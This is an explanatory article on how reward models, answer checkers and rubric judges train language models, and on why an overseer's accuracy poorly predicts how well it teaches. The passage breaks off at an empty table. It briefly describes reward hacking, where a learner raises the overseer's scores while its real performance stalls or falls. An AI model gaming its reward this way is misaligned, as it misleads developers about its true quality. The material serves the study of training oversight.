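# When accurate feedback fails to teach: choosing overseers for training AI models

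## How an overseer's feedback changes a model

During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Nothing in this stage favours the better of two answers to a question. Post-training adds that preference, so a person, a program or another model must grade, correct or demonstrate answers while the model trains. People cannot do much of this by hand, so programs and other models do most of the grading. In *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, each round of training requires grades for 8,192 new answers.

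An overseer is any model, program or person whose feedback trains another model. The model in training is the learner, which papers also call the policy, the actor or the student. The ground truth is the standard that the training should serve, such as actual correctness or considered human preference. Developers usually choose an overseer by how often it agrees with the ground truth. But the most accurate overseer may not produce the best learner if correct feedback can leave the learner unchanged, or if less accurate feedback can change it more.

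### Kinds of overseer

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score an answer with a single number. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. People typically rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, and developers split each ranking into pairs. They then fit the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people preferred. Training a learner on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

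An answer checker marks an answer right or wrong without needing a model of human taste. It compares the final answer with a key or runs a program against a set of tests. Some checkers are language models that compare an answer with a reference. Where no key exists, as in open-ended writing and much of medicine, a language model called a rubric judge can grade the answer against a list of written criteria. A process supervisor grades each step of the reasoning rather than only the result.

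Other overseers give feedback in forms besides a grade on one answer. A critique model writes comments that the learner or another model uses to revise the answer. A debate judge reads two models' arguments for opposing answers and picks a winner, and the verdict can serve as the debaters' reward. A weak labeller, which is a smaller or less capable model, supplies labels for a stronger model to learn from. Researchers use this setup to simulate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

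### Imitation and reinforcement

Feedback reaches the learner in two main ways. In imitation, the learner trains to reproduce text or labels it receives, such as a weak model's label, a demonstration, or an answer revised after a critique. In reinforcement learning, the learner writes its own answers, the overseer scores them, and the training procedure makes answers that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

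Wang and colleagues describe imitation and reinforcement learning with one formula. Every update pushes the learner towards or away from particular tokens, and a coefficient sets the strength and sign of each push. In plain imitation the coefficient is 1 for every token, so the overseer influences the learner only through the text it supplies, and a wrong label has as strong an effect as a right one. A common method between the two samples answers from the learner and trains it to imitate only those a checker approves. The coefficient is 1 for approved answers and 0 for the rest, so the learner is never pushed away from its mistakes. In reinforcement learning the coefficient depends on the score and can be negative. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on ready-made pairs of answers, also pushes in both directions, making the preferred answer more likely and the other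 less likely without a separate reward model.

The usual objective for reinforcement learning, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the learner and r the overseer's score. The first term is the average score over the answers the learner is likely to give, so the overseer's score for an answer the learner never writes has almost no effect on this average.

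The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the learner's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty grows very large if the learner starts to favour text that the reference model would almost never produce, which discourages degenerate answers that happen to score well. *DAPO* drops the term on the ground that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also omits it. Both used mathematics problems with checkable answers. The case for the penalty is stronger with a learned reward model, because there are more mistaken scores for the learner to drift towards.

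### What a score does to one answer

The simplest case is a learner with a separate adjustable number, a logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its logit. For this case Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive the rate at which training changes the logit z of an answer y, leaving the KL penalty aside:

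$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where r̄ is the mean reward over the learner's present answers. The bracket is the advantage: how far this answer's reward lies above or below what the learner gets on average. This rule, or a sampled estimate of it, is the policy gradient. In a real language model all answers share the same parameters, so a push on one also drags along others that resemble it, and the general formula has a further term for that.

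Suppose a learner gives a bad answer (reward 0) 59% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.5) 40% of the time and an excellent one (reward 1) 1% of the time. The mean reward is 0.21, and the push toward each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and that mean. Even though every score is accurate, the feedback mainly reinforces the mediocre answer, which gets a push of 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.116. The excellent answer gets 0.01 × 0.79 = 0.0079, about a fifteenth as much.

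Now suppose the overseer mistakenly scores the mediocre answer 0, so that it no longer distinguishes mediocre from bad. The mean falls to 0.01, the push on the excellent answer rises to 0.0099, and the mediocre answer gets a slight push downwards. The less accurate overseer therefore pushes the model harder towards the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the pull of mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, though their proof covers a simplified learner with a single prompt.

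Practical methods cannot add up over all possible answers, so they sample. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and is now a standard choice. For each prompt the learner writes a group of G answers, 64 in the original experiments, and the overseer scores them r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

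Every token of the answer then gets this advantage as its coefficient. (With a process supervisor, *DeepSeekMath* instead gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it.) If a checker approves two of eight answers, each approved answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58.

If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the learner learns nothing from the prompt even though the checker made no error. The same happens when all eight are wrong. *DAPO* reports that such prompts become more common as the learner improves, so fewer prompts in each batch teach it anything. Its remedy is to keep sampling until the batch contains only prompts with mixed results. This was the last of five changes to plain GRPO, and it raised the learner's score from 42 to 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics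 competition for school students, with no change in the checker's accuracy.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages on prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If one answer in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65; if four succeed, each gets only 1. This seems to matter little in practice. Khatri and colleagues compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and the three performed about equally well.

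### Two meanings of accuracy

The accuracy of an overseer that gives scores is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. It ranks a pair correctly if its scores put two answers to the same prompt in the same order as the ground truth does. Shang and colleagues use a stricter test, in which one good answer must outscore each of several worse ones. Random scores would pass half the time on pairs and a quarter of the time against three worse answers, so percentages from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

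Accuracy depends only on how an overseer ranks the answers. An overseer that scores two answers 0.51 and 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1. But the policy gradient depends on the size of the gap, and therefore on the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers the learner is likely to give.

For an overseer that says right or wrong, accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct, which combines two kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, separates the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a checker approves, from the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. For example, a checker that accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5" makes a false negative error. Suppose two checkers are tested on a set of answers, half of which are correct. One rejects a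 fifth of the correct answers and approves no wrong ones, while the other approves a fifth of the wrong answers and rejects no correct ones. Both are 90% accurate, but only the second makes errors that a model could learn to exploit. Accuracy also depends on the mix of answers in the test set. A checker that approved everything would score 90% if nine out of ten answers were correct.

Measured accuracy is also only as good as the ground truth it is measured against, and experimenters often use a substitute for that ground truth. Razin and colleagues used another, high-quality reward model because human judgements would have been too expensive. In their experiments, "perfectly accurate" means in perfect agreement with that model.

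### What it means to teach well

Teaching usefulness is how much the learner improves, as measured against the ground truth, when it trains on the overseer's feedback for a stated training budget. The definition includes the budget because an overseer can look good at one point in training and poor at another. One overseer may produce the fastest early gains, another the highest eventual performance, and a third the performance that best survives further training.

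Khatri and colleagues offer a way to pull speed and ceiling apart. From more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, they fitted the learner's pass rate R on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve in the amount of computation C:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling (here not an advantage). C_mid is the amount of computation at which the learner has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Some changes affected mostly the ceiling or mostly the speed. More precise arithmetic in the learner's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while a better way of running sampling and updating in parallel reached about the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. These experiments varied the training method and used only checkable mathematics,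 so they show that speed and ceiling are separate quantities, but not how much an overseer changes either.

According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model's performance typically levels off only late in training, far beyond the point where most runs on a limited budget end, and until then it rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. Comparing two overseers at an ordinary budget therefore mostly shows how fast the model improves under each.

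Stability must be checked separately from speed, because the fitted curve can only rise and real learners sometimes get worse. Razin and colleagues found that, during the first couple of passes through the training prompts, some imperfect reward models raised the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth reward itself did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models level off sooner and can turn into losses.

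Such losses are a form of reward hacking, in which the learner gets higher scores from the overseer while its performance against the ground truth stays flat or falls. Detecting this requires measuring the learner against the ground truth, or a trusted stand-in, at several points in training, because the overseer's own scores keep rising.

Studies of weak labellers use a measure of their own, performance gap recovered. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers train a small model on ground truth labels and record its performance (weak). They train a large model on the small model's labels (weak-to-strong), and another copy of the large model on ground truth labels (strong ceiling). Then

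$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the small model's answers, mistakes included, would recover none of it, and one that did worse than the small model would have a negative score. The measure is unstable when the gap is narrow. With a ceiling of 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's result changes the share recovered by 50 percentage points.

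## Scoring overseers for accuracy, and what the score predicts

The most direct way to compare overseers is to train a learner with each one and measure the learners against the ground truth. This is expensive, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the results are noisy because they also depend on the training algorithm, the learner's architecture and the amount of computation. Developers therefore usually start by scoring the overseers on a labelled benchmark, a fixed collection of answers of known quality.

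*RewardBench* (2024) is the best-known benchmark of this kind for reward models. Each item contains a prompt, a good answer, and an answer that is worse in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact. A public leaderboard ranks reward models by accuracy on these pairs. The ranking helps a developer choose an overseer only if reward models that score well also produce better learners.

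### Three studies from 2024

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report the most surprising result, though their evidence is the weakest. They trained reward models for different numbers of steps, so that accuracy ranged, for example, from 49% to 69% at judging relevance and from 64% to 77% at judging factuality. They used these reward models to train T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. For all three sizes of T5 model, the best one was trained with a reward model of moderate accuracy.

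Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting. But they evaluated the learners with other reward models, which were only 70% accurate on relevance, 78% on factuality and 71% on completeness. These models were hardly more accurate than the best overseers they tested, so their errors could account for much of the pattern. Chen and colleagues also used only one dataset and reported no correlation coefficients.

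Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, controlled accuracy more tightly. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the ground truth, with the other nine as overseers, which made 90 pairings. They trained the learner, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses an extra model to estimate the average reward. They then measured how much of the gain from training on the ground truth remained when the learner trained on the overseer instead.

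The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.61, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. More accurate reward models tended to teach better, but reward models of similar accuracy often led to quite different learners. The correlation was higher, at 0.75, when the overseer only picked the best of several answers and no training took place.

Wen and colleagues also looked for a test that better predicts PPO results. Testing overseers on the learner's own answers raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results only slightly, to 0.65. In a separate comparison, ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised it from 0.64 to 0.67. Accuracy on pairs that set a top answer against a middling one predicted PPO results best, probably because training moves the learner towards high-scoring answers, which the overseer must then tell apart. Testing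 on the same subject did not reliably help. Accuracy on mathematics problems had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics.

Of the three papers, only *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) measures learners by human votes. Frick, Li and colleagues had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had written to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, they paired the reward model's top-scoring answer with another chosen at random, then trained a learner on that model's pairs with direct preference optimisation. They put the nine learners on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

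The best predictor of a learner's rating was its reward model's accuracy on an earlier set of 16,038 human votes, with a correlation of about 0.77. Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the ratings. Four of the nine reward models left the learner with a rating slightly below the 1178 it had before training, though within the margin of error. One of these was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest. The 7-billion-parameter version of another reward model, InternLM2, produced a learner rated 1204, and the 20-billion-parameter version one rated 1173.

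Nine reward models are too few for a firm conclusion. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found it by comparing many candidate measures. They also chose the nine from high scorers on *RewardBench*, which leaves little variation for that benchmark to explain. Their training method also favours accuracy as a predictor, because it uses the scores only to pick the top answer and rank the rest, so the size of the gaps between scores has no effect on the learner.

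Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories of prompt predicted the learner's rating better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a learner can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) draws on this kind of result to argue for leaderboards designed to find failures instead of hiding them in an average.

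### The same scores for selection and for training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark and tests it against both uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real users and previously unpublished. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The sixth covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the reward model must score right answers above wrong ones by more than the right answers' scores differ from each other. Leading reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower than on the original benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about eight minutes to test.

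For the first comparison, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose. Malik and colleagues then trained the same model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests. The table gives some of the results. Its last two columns average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

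| Model the reward model was built from | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
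| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark predicted training results well at low scores, but not above about 50. Nine reward models from the same family as the learner, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, all produced learners that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these learners was trained with the second-lowest-scoring reward model. Part of this levelling may come from the method, because Malik and colleagues report each learner's score at its best checkpoint, which leaves out any later decline.

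The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models was the best at selection but nearly useless for training. It was built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the learner belonged to the Tulu family. The two families share the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training, yet all three Llama-based reward models produced much worse learners than the Tulu-based ones did. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Reward models also did worse, though by less, when their preference data came from different prompts than the PPO run. The same pattern appeared when Malik and colleagues used scores from other benchmarks instead, including Frick and colleagues'.

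They do not establish why a mismatch does so much harm, but they find that reward models slightly favour answers by the model they were built from. They advise using a high-scoring reward model's data and settings to train a reward model from the learner's own family, instead of downloading the high scorer itself.

### Why picking the best answer needs accuracy

Best-of-N selection leaves the learner as it is. The model writes N answers, the overseer scores them, and the user gets the one with the top score. If the overseer ranks answers perfectly, no other way of choosing can do better, and the proof is short. Let g be the ground truth and r the overseer's score. A perfect ranker puts answers in the same order as the ground truth, so the answer with the highest r also has the highest g:

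$$g(y_{\text{chosen}})=\max\{g(y_1),\dots,g(y_N)\}.$$

Any other selection rule must also return one of the same N answers, so it cannot do better than returning the best one. This holds for every possible sample, and therefore on average, and only the order of the scores matters.

Gradient training has no such guarantee, because it also depends on the gaps between the scores. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 by the ground truth. One overseer scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, and a second scores them 0, 0.99 and 1. Both rank the answers perfectly and would select the third. But under GRPO the middle answer gets an advantage of about −0.70 with the first overseer and +0.70 with the second, so training discourages it in the first case and reinforces it almost as strongly as the best answer in the second. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in overall scale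 but not in relative spacing. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

Best-of-N selection is also easier to predict because it stays close to the original model. Wen and colleagues use a standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N answers and ordinary ones, log N − (N−1)/N, which gives about 1.84 for N = 16. A model trained with PPO can move much further from the original and produce kinds of answers that the benchmark never covered.

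Even for selection, high but imperfect accuracy on pairs does not guarantee good choices. Suppose an overseer puts the worst of 16 answers at the top and orders the other 15 correctly. It ranks 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, but selects the worst answer every time. Such errors do more damage as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a bad answer that the overseer overrates. Frick and colleagues saw this on a set of programming problems, where many reward models eventually chose worse answers as the number of candidates rose towards 32. The four-answer format of *RewardBench 2* is itself a small best-of-N test, which probably helps explain why its scores closely match performance in selection.

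### Cheap rubric judges

Accurate rubric judges can be expensive, because the most reliable ones are large commercial models and even a modest training run needs about 100,000 graded answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) screened 52 language models as judges on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with a rubric for each. Apart from one model that almost never gave a verdict, they agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 51% to 95% of criteria. The researchers chose 12 of these judges and trained Qwen3 learners of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter learner on PRBench, which covers legal and financial questions.

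Three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the learners, and the results average over all three. Any two of these agreed on 84% to 91% of criteria, so they are only an approximate ground truth. The agreement measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of the criteria an overseer marks as met that the reference judge also marks as met. Recall is the share of the criteria the reference judge marks as met that the overseer also marks as met. The table shows eight of the 12 overseers on the mixture of hard and easier HealthBench questions. A dash means there was no completed run.

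| Overseer | F1 | 8B learner | 4B learner | 1.7B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
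| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

GPT-oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B learner reached 0.37 with GPT-oss 20B and 0.46 with Grok. The gap was smaller on the hard questions, at 0.28 against 0.32. Both smaller learners also ended below their starting points when trained with GPT-oss 20B. These figures come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

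LFM2 24B, a very weak overseer whose accuracy was close to chance, barely changed the 8B learner on this mixture but ruined the 1.7B learner. By the 50th round of training, the smaller learner's answers had shrunk from about 800 tokens to about one.

Training also failed with Qwen3 8B, an overseer with moderate agreement. Its F1 on the hard questions was about 0.76, level with Gemma 4 26B. When it graded the 8B learner, which started as a copy of the same model, the learner's score on those questions fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The 4B and 1.7B learners also got worse with this overseer, so self-grading cannot fully explain the failure. Qwen3 8B failed to return a verdict on 8% of criteria in the screening, the highest rate among the 12 models, but Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause of the decline.

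On the financial questions, six of the eight overseers produced learners that scored 0.45 or 0.46, although the overseers' F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. GPT-oss 120B had an F1 of 0.76, but its learner scored only 0.38. The 5,000-token limit on answers complicates this comparison, because answers grew during training until many reached it, including 96% of those in the GPT-oss 120B run.

Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-oss 20B. Most of the difference between Opus and Gemma comes from the price per token, because Opus cost about 296 times as much but used only about 3.9 times as many tokens. Across all three subjects, Gemma 4 26B brought the 8B learner within 0.010 of the best result on average, capturing 95% of the available improvement at a grading cost 98.8% below that of the reference judges. Choosing the cheapest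 overseer with at least 80% accuracy saved 99.7% and captured 82% of the improvement, though only 46% on the mixed medical questions.

Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, so another developer could not count on identifying an equivalent in advance. They also never trained a learner with a reference judge, because it would have cost too much, so a more expensive overseer might still have taught better. But agreement with the reference was not a good guide for choosing an overseer. Always picking the one whose verdicts correlated best with the reference captured 85% of the available improvement, the same share as always picking the second cheapest.

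The explanation they offer is that F1 and training use the verdicts differently. F1 counts every criterion equally. The reward weights them, with negative weights for criteria that describe faults:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j},$$

where v is 1 if the overseer marks criterion j as met and 0 if not, and w is the weight. GRPO then standardises the rewards within each prompt, so only differences between answers to the same prompt reach the learner.

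An overseer that gets more verdicts right can still train the learner worse. For example, a rubric has one criterion worth 8 points and two worth 1 point each. Answer P meets only the large one and deserves 0.8, and answer Q meets only the two small ones and deserves 0.2. One overseer wrongly credits P with both small criteria. It gets four of six verdicts right and scores the answers 1.0 and 0.2, which after standardising gives the same advantages as perfect grading. Another overseer's only mistake is missing the large criterion in P. It gets five of six verdicts right but scores the answers 0 and 0.2, so it trains the learner towards the worse answer.

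Plesner and colleagues did not test whether errors like these caused the differences between their learners. They also measured agreement on a fixed set of answers from before training, so this measure would not show whether an overseer became less reliable as the learner's answers changed.

### Evidence that better overseers teach better

The same experiments also provide evidence for choosing overseers by accuracy. Gemma 4 31B had the highest agreement on the medical questions, and always choosing it would have captured 91% of the available improvement for the 8B learner. Plesner and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of the learners' scores that controlled for the learner, subject, difficulty and reference judge. When they excluded the failed Qwen3 8B overseer, the overseer's identity explained a further 25.5% of the variation, and accuracy alone explained 16.5%, about two thirds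 as much. When they looked only at the 8B learner and included the failed overseer, identity explained 43.4% and no agreement measure explained more than 4.3%. Accuracy did not capture the reason that overseer failed.

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, found a clearer benefit from stronger overseers with a different kind of reward. Their overseer is a second language model, and the learner gets a higher reward for each token to which this model assigns a high probability, so the overseer gives no verdict on the answer. They trained a Qwen2.5 learner of 0.5 billion parameters with eight different overseers, including one with random weights as a control. Two other language models then compared the trained learner's answers to 805 prompts with those of the untrained learner.

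With the random overseer, the trained learner won 55.8% of comparisons. It won more often with every real overseer, and the largest, with about 4 billion parameters, tied for the best result at 70.0%. Against a version of the learner that its developer had tuned to follow instructions, the win rate rose from 22.8% with the random overseer to 34.0% with the largest. Within the Qwen family, however, a larger overseer brought no additional gain.

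This is good evidence that a more capable overseer can teach more, but Gorbett and Shirazi did not measure benchmark accuracy. Their reward also works much like imitation, because raising it moves the learner's distribution over answers towards the overseer's. The learner therefore benefits from whatever the overseer writes well, whereas an overseer that only marks answers passes on much less of its own ability. The learner was also very small, so a stronger model had plenty of room to improve it.

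### Reading a benchmark score

A score near or below chance is a good reason to reject an overseer. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the two reward models that scored below 25% gave the learner no meaningful improvement or made it much worse, and LFM2 24B, used as a rubric judge, failed in much the same way. But the minimum safe score depends on the learner. On the hard medical questions, LFM2 raised the 8B learner's score from 0.16 to 0.21 but lowered the 1.7B learner's from 0.08 to 0.03.

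Whether a score is low also depends on the benchmark. Human votes are inconsistent, so even good judges agree with them only moderately. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick and colleagues' summary of their study, the best judge matched 68.6% of votes on hard prompts. The reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias matched 59.1%, slightly fewer than a simple baseline that used answer length, yet it raised the learner's rating from 1178 to 1200. A developer who required at least 60% agreement would have rejected one of the four best teachers in the experiment.

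Among overseers that meet the minimum, a higher score is only a weak reason to prefer one over another, and it does not ensure that a reward model suits a learner from a different model family. It is safer to use the benchmark to shorten the list, then train the actual learner briefly with each remaining candidate and grade the results with a judge that was not used in the training. In Plesner and colleagues' setup, a run with an 8-billion-parameter learner took about 24 GPU-hours.

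## Checking that the scores separate the learner's own answers

A short training run with each candidate overseer is the safest test, but a developer can learn a good deal before any training starts. The developer samples several answers to each training prompt from the learner, scores them with the overseer, and looks at how far apart the scores lie. Razin and colleagues measure this distance with the reward variance. For a prompt x, a learner π and an overseer's score r, it is

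$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

The last expression is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers that the learner writes independently. Answers that the learner almost never writes barely affect this average, however well or badly the overseer scores them.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so two overseers with the same accuracy can have different variances. Dividing all of an overseer's scores by 1,000 leaves its accuracy unchanged but divides the variance by a million. A random number generator can have a very high variance and still rank only half the pairs correctly. Variance therefore measures how strongly an overseer's scores change the learner, while accuracy measures how often they change it in the right direction.

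Multiplying an overseer's scores by a constant changes their variance, so the variances of different overseers can be compared only on a common scale. Razin and colleagues sample ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divide each overseer's scores by the standard deviation of all 5,000. They then average the variance within each prompt. Because the total variance on this scale is 1, the result is roughly the share of variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts. For example, an overseer may give high scores to every answer to an easy question. Variation between prompts doesn't help the learner, because training compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

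### Why closely spaced scores slow training

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a narrow spread limits the size of the update. If V is the learner's average reward on a prompt, then

$$\|\nabla V\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}[r]^{2/3},$$

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how sensitive the learner's logits are to its parameters, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores over the learner's answers. The average reward itself does not appear on the right. A learner whose answers are all equally bad gets as weak a push as one whose answers are all equally good. The reason is the rule for a single answer given earlier, in which the push is the answer's probability times its advantage. When the likely answers all score about the same, each has a tiny advantage, and an unlikely answer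 with a large advantage has a tiny probability.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, partly compensates for a narrow spread of scores by rescaling updates according to the recent size of the gradient. But it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with a narrow spread still contributes almost nothing next to prompts with wider spreads. The rescaling would correct much of the problem if the spread were equally narrow on every prompt.

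The 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and T5, two small, old models, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts on which the untrained learner's rewards were low and nearly identical. Reinforcement learning hardly improved the answers to these prompts. Imitating good answers did improve them, because its gradient does not depend on differences in reward. Raising the learning rate, sampling more varied answers and rewarding variety did not solve the problem. A short phase of imitation before reinforcement learning worked best. On some datasets, demonstrations for only 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after demonstrations for all of them.

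In their later paper, Razin and colleagues turn the bound on one update into a bound on training time. Let t be the time until the learner's average reward on some prompt has risen by γ (here a chosen amount of improvement, not a sensitivity). Then

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

L is now the maximum length of an answer, J is the largest sensitivity of the logits during training, λ is the weight of the KL penalty, and π₀ is the learner before training. The variance is averaged over all training prompts. The bound is the same whether the improvement is in the overseer's own score or in the ground truth reward.

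The main step of the proof is to show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. Showing that the gradient starts small would not be enough, because it could still grow quickly once training began.

The useful part of the bound is its exponent, which means that the minimum time rises tenfold if the variance falls to a thousandth of its value. The bound does not predict how long an actual run will take, because for answers of up to 512 tokens the factor 8L² alone is about two million, which makes the guaranteed minimum extremely short.

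### How a perfect ranker can teach slowly

A second theorem shows that, for any starting learner, there is a perfectly accurate overseer under which a given improvement takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it comes quickly. Razin and colleagues build the slow overseer by ranking all the answers correctly but keeping their scores within a very narrow range. The fast one gives a high score to a single good answer and low scores to all the others, which it ranks in reverse. With n possible answers, it ranks at most 2/n of the pairs correctly, or 0.2% if there are a thousand answers. The time it needs grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the learner's starting probability of writing the good answer, so even this overseer teaches quickly only if the learner already writes that answer now and then.

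The general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy some overseers teach fast and others slowly. The theorem does not imply that accurate overseers are worse.

All of these results assume exact gradients, averaged over every possible answer, and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The bound on training time covers ordinary language models, but the comparison of the two overseers applies only to tabular learners, the simplified kind described earlier, which have a separate logit for every answer.

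A small example shows the effect in numbers. A tabular learner has four possible answers to a prompt, and two overseers score them.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
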